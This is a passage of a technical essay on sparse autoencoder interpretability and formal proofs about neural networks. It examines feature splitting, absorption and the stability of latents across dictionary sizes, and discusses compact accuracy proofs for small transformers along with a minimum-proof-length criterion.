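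The latents above the threshold have to replace old ones. Leask and colleagues link every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. For each connected group, they then remove the old latents from the smaller SAE and insert the new ones from the larger SAE. A group with one old latent and two new ones is a case of splitting. Adding the novel latents and swapping the groups each reduced the error on average, and doing both step by step turns the smaller dictionary into the larger one.

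Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 are novel, meaning they have no close match in the 768-latent dictionary. The other 879 replace the 768 old latents, a net gain of only 111. Novel latents therefore account for about 86% of the growth, and splitting accounts for little of it.

One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 3.29, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger dictionary's error is also higher on these inputs, but by half as much. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern on average across all 657 novel latents. A proof based on the smaller dictionary would have fewer cases but need a larger error allowance on such inputs.

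The threshold could misclassify some combinations as new information. A latent that combines two perpendicular directions in equal parts, such as "blue" and "square", has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, just above the threshold. With three such directions the cosine is 0.58, so the latent would count as novel even if the smaller dictionary had all three. But adding it would raise the error, and latents below the threshold tended to lower it, so such combinations are probably a minority. Shi and colleagues report that adding all the novel latents reduces the error by about 10%. They also point out that the similarities vary continuously, so any threshold imposes a sharp cutoff on a gradual change.

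Stitching compares the directions of latents, whereas a case is a set of inputs. In these two small dictionaries, similarity in direction predicts similarity in activation well, accounting for 87% of its variation among pairs of latents with a cosine above 0.5.

### Latents made of other latents

Some latents in the larger dictionaries closely matched several latents in a smaller one, as a "blue square" latent would match separate latents for "blue" and "square". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE, on a GPT-2 dictionary of 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. These descriptions explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

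The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. To test such descriptions, Leask and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o-mini the meta-latents of one latent and asked it which of five latents they described. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

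The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from that SAE and then retraining the encoder made the descriptions only slightly worse. Much of the large dictionary therefore seems to consist of combinations of directions that a small dictionary also contains.

If the 2,304 meta-latents could replace the 49,152 latents as cases, the number of latents would fall by a factor of 21 and the number of pairs by a factor of about 455. But each active latent would become about four active meta-latents, so a token with 42 active latents could have up to 170 active meta-latents, and its co-active pairs could rise from about 880 to about 14,000. The proof would also have to allow for the 45% of the variance that the meta-latents do not explain.

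Shi and colleagues note that the meta-SAE reconstructs decoder weights, which are only directions, without testing activations or interventions. The decomposition therefore can't rule out that the network has a separate Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for scientists and for German. The number 2,304 is also no better a candidate than 49,152 for the true number of cases, because Leask and colleagues chose both numbers.

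### The latent for S that is silent on "short"

Even when two latents point in the same direction, absorption can make them activate on different inputs. Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B by having it name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. They gave the model a few worked examples and then a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded its activations at the word. For each letter, they used the correct answers to train a linear probe, which is a simple classifier. They compared the probe with the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to it.

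In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and a k of 59, the latent for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81. The F1 score combines the share of S words that activate the latent with the share of its activations that fall on S words, and its maximum is 1. This latent does not activate on "short" while a latent for that word is active, although the probe classifies the word correctly and the model can spell it.

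Chanin and colleagues used ablation to find where the information about the letter had gone. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how much this changed the gap between the model's score for the correct letter and its average score for the other letters. Setting the "short" latent to zero lowered the gap by more than 6, according to Shi and colleagues, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. Chanin and colleagues then removed only the part of the "short" latent that lies along the probe's direction and repeated the ablation. The effect disappeared, so the model had been getting the letter from that part.

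That part is small, since the cosine between the "short" latent and the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of the cosine for the main S latent. But the "short" latent activates about five times as strongly as the main S latent, so the two contribute similar amounts in the S direction.

A proof that the model correctly names the first letter of words starting with S would need one case for the main latent and another for the "short" latent. Absorption therefore raises the number of latents needed to cover one property.

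### Measuring absorption

Measuring absorption first requires separating it from ordinary splitting. In one SAE, the letter L has one latent for "l" and one for "L". Together they cover the letter well, and a proof could use two cases. Chanin and colleagues therefore start by building a set of main latents for each letter, adding a latent whenever it raises the F1 score of a classifier built on the set by more than 0.03.

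They then look for words that leave the whole set silent although the probe classifies them correctly. Such a word counts as absorbed if it passes two tests. In an ablation, one other latent must have an effect at least 1.0 larger than that of any rival. That latent's direction must also have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. The measure is

absorption rate = absorbed words / words of that letter that the probe recognises

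In the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, the absorption rate rose with dictionary size and fell as k increased. Shi and colleagues give average rates of up to about 0.35. If the probe recognises 1,000 words for a letter and 350 of them have their own absorbing latents, covering the letter would take 351 cases instead of one.

Chanin and colleagues think the rate is probably an underestimate, because it leaves out words for which several latents share the absorbed direction and words on which a main latent is weakened but still active. Shi and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the thresholds were set by hand and nobody has estimated the false positive rate. The measure also fails after layer 17. By then the model has copied the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off a latent at the word has little effect.

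Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, revised the measure to include partial and shared absorption. Their version does not use ablation. For each word, M is the amount that the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, and A is the amount that other latents contribute. If M is smaller than the amount present in the model's activation, the word's score is

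A / (A + M)

and otherwise it is zero. The final score is the average over all the words that the probe classifies correctly. Suppose that the activation contains 10 units along the probe's direction, of which the main latents supply 4 and other latents supply 5. The score is then 5/9, or about 0.56. Under the original measure this word would not count at all, because a main latent is still active on it.

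The revised score works in every layer, but it no longer tests whether the model uses the absorbed information. With the published settings, any latent with a positive component along the probe's direction adds to A. Directions in superposition overlap by chance, so this overlap may account for part of the score.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption increased with size for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. It also increased in the Gemma Scope SAEs for two models as the dictionaries grew from about 16,000 latents to a million. A larger k reduced absorption. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their own SAEs on the same 500 million tokens, so their larger dictionaries had less data per latent, which may explain part of the increase. A 2026 audit of SAEBench advised against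 using two of SAEBench's other tests but, as Shi and colleagues note, did not examine the absorption score.

### Latents that recur in every larger dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports that dictionaries of different sizes share a large core, as its recovery principle predicts, which suggests that some cases survive a change of size. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on each of two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers, so each input here is a text rather than a token in its context. The training data came from about 90 million texts. The researchers set k to 32 for dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 64 for the next three sizes and 128 for the two largest.

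The researchers matched the latents in each dictionary with those in every larger one. Two latents could match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one match per pair of dictionaries. For each pair, the researchers found the largest possible set of matches. They called a latent persistent if it had a match in every larger dictionary.

| Latents | Larger dictionaries to match | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron |
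|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 8 | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 5 | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 2 | 48.5% | 38.9% |

The share of latents in the core is highest at the middle dictionary size and falls below half at 32,768, although latents at that size need partners in only two other dictionaries. The number of core latents keeps growing, from 303 to 2,974 and then 15,881 in the Gemini dictionaries, so the core's size does not give a fixed number of cases.

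A cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, so a latent can change considerably and still count as persistent. Peng and colleagues also matched latents by their activity, which is more relevant to a proof, requiring a correlation of at least 0.7 across the texts. By this test, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted. But with a correlation of 0.7, one latent's strength accounts for only about half of the variation in the other's, so a persistent latent could still become active or inactive on many inputs.

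The latents that persist in larger dictionaries tend to be the common ones. A larger dictionary has about as many broad latents as a smaller one and adds a long tail of narrow ones. By contrast, when Peng and colleagues sorted the same texts into clusters, the clusters shrank as their number grew. The average cluster must shrink in any such partition, because each text belongs to only one cluster. With an SAE, a text can activate both a broad latent and a narrow one, so a larger dictionary can add cases without dividing the old ones. The proof must then account for more overlap between cases.

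Some latents in small dictionaries respond to several subjects. One latent in the Gemini dictionary of 4,096 latents responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The dictionary of 131,072 latents has separate latents for these. A single argument could hardly cover all four, so the larger dictionary probably gives better cases in this example.

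Peng and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five different mixtures of texts and found that any two shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the data, the share was at most 15%. The dictionaries therefore share much more than similarity between the datasets alone would explain, but in most comparisons more than half of the latents still depend on the data.

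### Broad latents that disappear and return

To test what happens to broad latents, Peng and colleagues embedded single words and looked for latents that identify their first letters. In the Gemini dictionaries, a general latent for words beginning with "a" is present in the dictionary with 512 latents, breaks down in the one with 2,048, and reappears in the one with 131,072. The table shows what percentage of words in each group activate the general latent and what percentage activate a narrower latent for that group.

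| Words beginning with | General, 512 | General, 2,048 | General, 131,072 | Narrow, 2,048 | Narrow, 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | 100% | – | 87% |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 95% | 87% | 75% |
| ap | 88% | 34% | 93% | 89% | 80% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 98% | 78% | 77% |

At a dictionary size of 2,048, the narrow latents contain part of the general "a" direction, as in absorption. At 131,072, each narrow latent has its own direction and is usually active with the general latent.

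Not every latent responds perfectly to its group. If they all did, the first change would be a refinement and the second a regrouping, as in the example of pets, dogs and cats. At dictionary size 2,048, at least 11% of "ab" words activate both the general latent and the narrow one. At 131,072, at least 20% activate the general latent without the narrow one. The "ab" words therefore have more than one activation pattern at both sizes, even though the model may treat them alike.

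Whether the general latent disappears seems to depend more on k than on the number of latents. The dictionary with 2,048 latents had a k of 32, and the one with 131,072 had a k of 128. When Peng and colleagues also gave the smaller dictionaries a k of 128, the general latent no longer disappeared. They suggest that too low a k may be the main reason for this kind of splitting, which fits SAEBench's finding that a larger k reduces absorption.

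Raising k did not make the dictionaries more alike overall. Peng and colleagues replaced the dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents with versions that had a k of 128, and matched these to the same larger dictionaries as before. Persistence at 4,096 latents fell from 72.6% to 58.7% for Gemini and from 69.4% to 63.6% for Nemotron. It rose in only one of the six comparisons, from 38.9% to 41.5% for the Nemotron dictionary of 32,768 latents. So a setting that preserves the broad latents can reduce the number of latents that recur.

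Broad and narrow latents often coexist in the largest dictionary. In the Gemini dictionary of 131,072 latents, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs in which one latent is usually active whenever a narrower one is. One chain of such pairs runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. A proof that used these latents would have to consider the interaction within each pair, a step that full absorption would have avoided.

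### The same size with a different random start

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same model and data that differ only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward network in the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Latents also varied with the seed in several layers of three language models, on two datasets and with several SAE designs.

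A proof would have the same number of latents with either dictionary, but about 92,000 latents in each would have no counterpart in the other. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break down activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

SAEs trained with a penalty on total strength were more consistent across seeds than SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest entries, even at the same sparsity. But theorems predict endless splitting under this penalty, so a design can be relatively stable from one run to the next and still be sensitive to size.

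Peng and colleagues ran a similar check by retraining three of their Gemini dictionaries with another seed. The share of latents that had a match after retraining was 92% at size 512, 87% at 4,096 and 54% at 32,768. These figures help separate the effect of size from that of chance. At 512, only 59% of latents persist in the larger dictionaries, far below the 92% that had a match after retraining, so size makes a substantial difference. At 32,768, 48% persist, close to the 54% that had a match after retraining, so most of the latents that fail to persist might have changed even if the dictionary had not grown.

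The number of persistent latents was more stable than the latents themselves. With the new seed, it changed from 2,974 to 2,979 in the dictionary of 4,096 latents and from 15,881 to 15,998 in the dictionary of 32,768. The number is therefore reproducible for a given dictionary size and training method, though it changes with dictionary size.

### How far the findings conflict

Leask and colleagues find that 43% of the latents in a larger dictionary have no close match in a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues find that about 70% of the latents in a smaller dictionary recur in a larger one. These figures seem to disagree partly because they are shares of different dictionaries, and both can be true of the same pair. If every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 had its own partner in a dictionary of 8,192, half of the latents in the larger dictionary would still have no partner.

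The matching rules also differ. Leask and colleagues let several latents match the same one, while Peng and colleagues allow each latent only one partner. Both studies use a threshold of 0.7 for their main comparisons, but the threshold for Gemma Scope is 0.4, which makes it easier for a latent to count as matched. Percentages from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

The results on seeds conflict less than they first appear to. Peng and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's threshold and found that agreement between seeds fell steeply at 32,768 latents. The 30% agreement that Paulo and Belrose found at about 131,000 latents would continue that trend, although the models are different and Peng and colleagues did not retrain their largest dictionary.

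The findings on absorption are harder to reconcile. Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption grew with size in dictionaries of up to a million latents, whereas Peng and colleagues found that broad latents return in large dictionaries, or never disappear if k is high enough. This may be because a k of 128 is enough for the embedding of a single word but too low for a token in Gemma 2 2B, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's earlier estimate was about 200. The tests also differ in what they count as a failure. Peng and colleagues check whether a latent's strength exceeds a threshold, so a latent that is weaker on some words can still pass. In SAEBench, the same weakening can count as partial absorption.

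Evidence from embedding models alone is not enough to settle the question. Peng and colleagues suggest testing their theory next on the residual stream, the main activations inside a language model. The proofs also need crosscoders, but all of these comparisons use SAEs.

Latents that do not persist matter more to a proof than their share suggests. Suppose that a text activates 32 latents and that each has an independent 70% chance of being persistent. Then only about one text in 90,000 would activate no other kind. If common latents raised the chance to 90%, about 3% of texts would. Matching latents one at a time does not show whether two dictionaries sort the texts in the same way, since they could do so using different latents.

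The shared core is also a small part of a large dictionary. The 15,881 persistent latents from the 32,768-latent Gemini dictionary correspond to 12% of the latents in the 131,072-latent dictionary, and to about 1.5% of its pairs. Even if the whole core reflects the network's own features, nearly all of the pair term would come from pairs that include at least one latent outside it. A proof could take its cases from the core alone, but its error allowance would then have to cover everything the other latents represent.

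## Finished proofs that took their cases from elsewhere

Dictionaries of different sizes supply different cases, but the number of cases might vary even without a dictionary. This can be checked in proofs about small networks, where researchers chose the cases by hand after studying the weights. In the most detailed of these studies, proofs about the same network use many different numbers of cases, each with its own bound and proof length.

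### A network that finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It reads four numbers between 0 and 63 and outputs the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers trained 151 versions from different random starting points, and on average these give the right answer on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

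The attention head takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, whatever the last number in the sequence is. If the largest number is 50 and the next largest is 45, the 50 gets about 480 times as much weight. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, average accuracy stayed at 99.9%.

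Because the head takes a weighted average, a sequence such as [12, 31, 50, 7] behaves like a mixture of simpler sequences that contain 12 or 31 but not both. Gross and colleagues call a sequence pure if it has at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. They prove that the network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on every pure sequence with the same largest and last numbers that uses only numbers from the original. For [12, 31, 50, 7], these pure sequences include [12, 12, 50, 7] and [31, 50, 50, 7].

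There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number and a smaller third number, about 1/190 of the number of inputs. The program also has to vary how often the third number occurs. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%, which is below the true accuracy partly because the program uses the worst case for the order of the numbers.

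The cubic proof takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) arithmetic operations, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force, a four-million-fold reduction. Having fewer cases explains only a little of this reduction. Most of it comes from computing tables in advance that record how each number affects the attention weights and the output. The program can then check a case by combining a few table entries, without running the network.

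### Many case counts for one network

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 variants that avoid going through every combination of three numbers. The variants rely on small numbers getting very little attention. For a given largest and last number, the program puts all third numbers that are far enough below the largest into one case and assumes the most harmful effect any of them could have. As in the example of four-digit strings, each case then passes or fails as a whole. There are only 2,080 pairs of a largest and a last number, so the proof is even shorter, but the bound drops to about 70%.

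| Proof | What the cases distinguish | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Largest, last and third number | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Largest and last number, with small third numbers merged | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, simpler arithmetic | Largest and last number, with small third numbers merged | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Both sub-cubic proofs in the table use the same cases and about the same amount of computation, but one bound is twice the other because the programs differ in how they add two effects that depend on the same number y. If one effect is y and the other is −y, with y between 0 and 10, their sum is always 0. But a program that finds the lowest value of each separately gets 0 and −10, so its lower bound on the sum is −10. The better proof avoids most of this error by moving the average part of one effect into the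 other before finding the worst case. Another variant also takes about 2²¹ operations but guarantees an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

Gross told Filan that he had chosen the proof length first. He would decide, for example, that the computation should grow no faster than the cube of the vocabulary size, and then look for the cases that captured the most variation within that limit. With a cubic limit, he could split the inputs by their last, largest and second-largest numbers, or by the last number, the largest number and the output under consideration. He could also use different splits for different parts of the network. The number of cases was therefore partly set before he searched for a proof.

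In all these proofs, each possible largest number had its own case. Gross called this "in some sense" an artifact of one-hot encoding, which gives the network each number as a list of 64 entries, with a 1 in the place for that number and zeros elsewhere. Nothing in the input indicates that 41 is closer to 42 than to 7, so an argument about 41 does not automatically carry over to 42. Even the 64 cases that every strategy shares may therefore reflect the input format as much as the algorithm the network learned. Language models also receive their tokens as one-hot lists.

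The case count does reflect something about the network when the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, most of them to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers between 0 and 63, and used the same strategies on them.

| Numbers in the sequence | Possible inputs | Brute-force operations | Cubic operations | Cubic bound | Sub-cubic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 2⁴⁷ | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 70.2% |
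| 5 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 91.4% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 1.3 × 10³⁶ | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For an input of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof still uses the same 87,360 combinations and runs in under two minutes. This works because the network's answer depends mainly on one number, however many others there are. If the network had combined all 20 numbers in a complicated way, these cases would have given a poor bound.

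Comparing networks under a fixed strategy gives more information about them than comparing case counts. Several of the sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as if they depended only on the size of each number. Gross and colleagues found that the same proof tended to give tighter bounds for those of the 151 networks where this approximation was more accurate. In the strategy with the clearest trend, its accuracy explained 41% of the variation in the bound. The cases and the proof length were the same for every network.

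### Why shorter proofs lose so much

Attention scores in this network come from multiplying four matrices. A single pattern, the effect of a number's size, dominates the product and is about 620 times as strong as the next largest. The rest looks like random noise and has almost no effect on the answers. A proof can confirm this by computing the product and checking it directly.

Skipping the matrix multiplication saves computation, but the proof can then use only the size of the leftover noise in each matrix, and must assume that the four sets of errors reinforce one another as much as possible. Because the errors actually mostly cancel, the resulting error allowance is orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy bound becomes vacuous. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless noise, and suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors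 don't build up.

Multiplying a few matrices is feasible even in a large model. But Gross pointed out to Filan that most networks have non-linear steps between the matrices, and a proof then has to consider all the ways those steps could interact. This can take as much work as running the network on every input. In slides for the NeurIPS 2024 conference, Gross and colleagues list the problem's exponential growth with the number of layers as unsolved.

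Dictionaries face a similar difficulty. Gross gave the example of random directions in a high-dimensional space, which are almost always nearly at right angles. Proving this for a particular set of directions generally means comparing every pair, so a dictionary of n latents would need about n²/2 comparisons just to bound their overlap. Gross suggested training networks further to suppress the noise, or arranging the directions systematically so that a short argument covers them all. Sampling some of the matrix entries would also take less computation, but the guarantee would hold only with high probability.

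### One calculation for every sum

Symmetry can reduce the number of cases much further. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59. It has 512 ReLU neurons, and its attention is fixed to average the two inputs. There are 3,481 pairs of inputs (a, b) and 59 candidate answers c for each pair, which makes 205,379 combinations.

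The network places each number on a circle, at four different frequencies. Nearly every neuron responds mainly to one frequency ω and has its own angle φ on the circle. The weights that connect it to the output follow an angle of almost exactly 2φ. Leaving out a factor that depends on a − b, the neurons of one frequency together give candidate c a score of roughly

sum over neurons of w × ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(ωc + 2φ)

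where w is the neuron's weight. The angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so Yip and colleagues treat each neuron as a thin rectangle under a curve and the sum as an estimate of the area. The exact area is

⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer.

Changing a, b or c moves the curve round the circle or changes its shape, but its slope is never steeper than 2. The estimate's error therefore has an upper bound that depends only on this slope limit and the positions and widths of the rectangles. One calculation for each of the four frequencies covers all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c, so the proof needs only four cases. The work grows with the number of neurons, whereas brute force takes work that grows with the number of neurons times the number of inputs.

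The drawback is again a loose bound. The guaranteed error is between 48% and 70% of the average size of the area, while the actual error is between 3% and 5%. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, but Yip and colleagues did not find a way to account for this with little computation.

Their result also bounds only part of the network's computation and does not yet prove that the network is accurate. It leaves out some smaller contributions to the scores, and the factor that depends on a − b brings the main signal close to zero for some pairs of inputs. Four cases are enough for a theorem about the error in the area, but a proof of accuracy might therefore have to treat different values of a − b separately, which could raise the number of cases to several dozen.

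### One run for 14,400 inputs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain accuracy bounds. Their main task uses the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to name the single rearrangement xy that has the same effect as combining them. There are 14,400 possible inputs. The researchers trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, and found that many of them come close to an idealised network with a strong symmetry. In the idealised network, the score for an answer z depends only on

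x⁻¹zy⁻¹

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. This expression equals "no change" exactly when z is the right answer. The right answer therefore leads every wrong answer by the same margin on all 14,400 inputs, and running the idealised network once is enough to measure it.

The rest of the proof compares the idealised network with the trained one. For each input, the program computes how far apart the two networks' scores could be. If that difference is less than the margin, the trained network must be correct on that input. The accuracy bound is the share of inputs that pass this test.

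The number of cases in this proof depends on which part is counted. Measuring the margin takes one case, but the comparison still goes through all 14,400 inputs. The proof is faster than brute force because it doesn't calculate a separate score for each of the 120 answers. In theory, its computation grows with the square of the number of rearrangements, while brute force grows with the cube. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

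The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and Wu and colleagues found that the weights in many of these departed from the idealised pattern. For example, some networks used different values for a quantity that must be constant for the symmetry to hold. These networks also tended to perform worse and have larger weights. Whether all the inputs can be merged into one case thus depends on the individual network, even when the task and architecture are the same.

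Wu and colleagues also tested an earlier explanation of these networks, by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, which sorts the rearrangements into blocks called cosets. For example, the 24 rearrangements that send a particular object to a particular place form one coset. Each neuron's input weights are nearly constant within its cosets, so a proof can check only one member of each. All 100 networks fit this description, but the resulting bound was vacuous for every network. On one example network, the proof from cosets guaranteed 0% accuracy, compared with 100% for the proof from symmetry.

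The cosets correctly describe which inputs each neuron responds to in the same way, but not how the neurons combine to produce an answer, so the proof has to assume the worst case for that step. Latents could have the same weakness, since a list of the inputs that activate each latent does not explain how later layers use that latent. Wu and colleagues add that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because their method of turning the explanation into a proof may have been unnecessarily pessimistic.

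*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), a later paper on modular addition, proves that three idealised networks built from square and cosine waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of hidden neurons approaches infinity. A guarantee for a particular trained network would also require comparing the idealised network with the trained weights, the step that used most of Wu and colleagues' computation.

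### Whether language has such symmetries

Filan objected that rearrangements and modular addition are unusually favourable examples, because the mathematics of groups is the study of symmetry and language is much less regular. Gross replied that the proofs need only inputs that the network treats alike and differences that it ignores. He expected to find both in language, where synonyms should behave similarly and could share a case. He thought a network that generalises at all must treat some new inputs like ones it has seen.

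The symmetry in the idealised group network is exact, but two synonyms are rarely interchangeable in every sentence. A proof that treated two synonyms as one case would have to add the differences between them to its error allowance, and that allowance is already too large in the crosscoder proposal to give a useful bound for a whole model.

Yip and colleagues describe their method as highly labour-intensive and consider automated tools necessary for any practical use. Gross and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such proofs can scale to larger models, and think that much depends on whether interpretability can scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, explanations of how models work are often still incomplete, and require far more resources as models grow and their computations spread over many components.

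The small tasks also had precisely defined right answers, so the researchers knew what to look for. Anyone who wants to prove that a network finds the largest number will try grouping inputs by their largest number. There is no equally obvious way to group the texts on which a language model predicts the next word.

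## What a case decomposition independent of the dictionary would require

When researchers chose cases by hand for proofs about small networks, they had a particular theorem in mind. SAE training involves no theorem, and the latents change with settings unrelated to the network. The failures described so far suggest what a list of cases would need for its length to be a fact about the network.

### The requirements

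Leask and colleagues define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic. Their definition is about latents, so it needs some adjustment to apply to sets of inputs.

Uniqueness means that two people who analyse the same network should arrive at the same cases. Retraining breaks this requirement, since two SAEs with about 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Only the sets of inputs have to match, because two dictionaries can describe identical cases with different directions.

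Completeness means that no feature is missing. The GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents is incomplete because it has no counterpart to the "make sure" latent in the next larger dictionary.

Atomicity is harder to carry over. The Einstein latent is not atomic because it breaks down into scientists, German and so on. But any case that contains at least two inputs can be divided, so the only indivisible cases are single inputs, and using those as the cases is brute force. A workable definition has to refer to the proof. A case is atomic if dividing it would neither tighten the bound nor shorten the proof. In the example of four-digit strings, dividing the case for the one last digit that failed raised the bound from 90% to 99%. Dividing any of the nine cases that passed would only have added cases.

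A sound proof also has to cover every input, including those that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Leask and colleagues replaced GPT-2 small's activations with each SAE's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's predictive performance survived. On a scale where 0 is the model with those activations set to zero and 1 is the original model, the smallest dictionary scored 0.915 and the largest, with 128 times as many latents, scored 0.980. Even the largest dictionary loses some performance, and an average does not show which inputs account for the loss. A decomposition could cover the badly reconstructed inputs by running the network on each of them, but each would then count as a case.

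The cases should also be stable when the dictionary's size, random seed or training data changes. In the embedding models that Peng and colleagues studied, each of these changes replaced 40% or more of the latents in at least one comparison. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add the number of active latents to the list of settings that change what an SAE learns. A theorem about French text may have different cases from one about English, but neither theorem's cases should depend on which texts the SAE was trained on.

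The cases must also be based on what the network computes. SAEs learn from activations, which partly reflect the statistics of the input text. Researchers who trained SAEs on networks with random weights found that the usual aggregate scores often cannot show whether an SAE has captured computation that the network learned. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the latents, or their number, describe anything the network does.

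Finally, the decomposition requires a specified theorem and bound, because the number of cases depends on both. Specifying them also resolves a conflict between completeness and grounding. When a layer stores more information than later layers use, as in the example of ten digits used only as odd or even, a complete list of its features is longer than the list of cases a proof needs. Once the theorem is specified, a list is complete for the proof if it contains every distinction the theorem depends on.

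### The least proof length

These requirements point to a natural candidate, which is a construction from the proofs discussed above and not a published result. Fix a network, a distribution of inputs, a bound b and a proof system, meaning the rules for writing proofs and for measuring their length. For any decomposition C of the inputs into cases, let ℓ(C, b) be the length of the shortest proof that uses C and reaches the bound. Then define

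L*(b) = the minimum of ℓ(C, b) over all decompositions C

The minimum ranges over latents from SAEs of every size and seed, neurons, cases chosen by hand and the brute-force list of single inputs.

A decomposition independent of the dictionary would have to minimise the length of the proof, not the number of cases. One case is always enough, because it can contain every input, and its "argument" can consist of running the network on all of them.

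L* also has to include the length of the general argument that the program is correct, which Gross and colleagues leave out of their measure. The omission is harmless in their proofs, where the argument is short, but not in a minimum over all programs. A program could compare the weights with a stored copy, find that they match and print the true accuracy. It would run almost instantly, but the argument for its correctness would have to contain the whole brute-force calculation.

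With that repair, L* no longer depends on any one dictionary. Training a new SAE might lead to a shorter proof than anyone had found before, but the minimum already took that proof into account. By the same reasoning, a particular dictionary gives only an upper limit:

L*(b) ≤ ℓ(C, b)

Cases chosen by hand also give upper limits on L*. For a typical network that finds the largest of four numbers, the cubic proof shows that L* is at most about 2²⁵ operations for a bound of 95.3%, and a sub-cubic proof shows that it is at most 2²¹ for a bound of 70.2%. L* never falls as b rises, because a proof of a high bound also proves every lower one.

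L* still depends on the bound, as these figures suggest, and on the input distribution, since a crude argument may be enough for common inputs while rare ones need a long argument. It also depends on the proof system. A system that accepts sampling allows much shorter proofs, and adding axioms to a logical system can shorten some proofs enormously.

L* also does not always determine a number of cases. One shortest proof might make many short checks and another a few long ones, with the same total length. The case count would be a fact about the network, relative to the theorem and proof system, only if all the shortest proofs had the same number of cases.

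A program could in principle compute L* by trying every proof shorter than the brute-force one, since there are only finitely many. In practice the search is infeasible, because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of just 1,000 bits. Deciding whether a statement has a proof below a given length is NP-complete in standard systems, so no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. In propositional logic, even approximating the length of the shortest proof to within a constant factor is NP-hard. These results concern the hardest statements, and theorems about trained networks could be easier.

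Lower limits on L* are also hard to prove. A single short proof is enough to bring the upper limit down, but showing that L* exceeds some value requires ruling out every shorter proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that the noise in a network's weights often has no short explanation, which would keep L* high, but they have not proved it.

### Dictionaries that keep parent and child together

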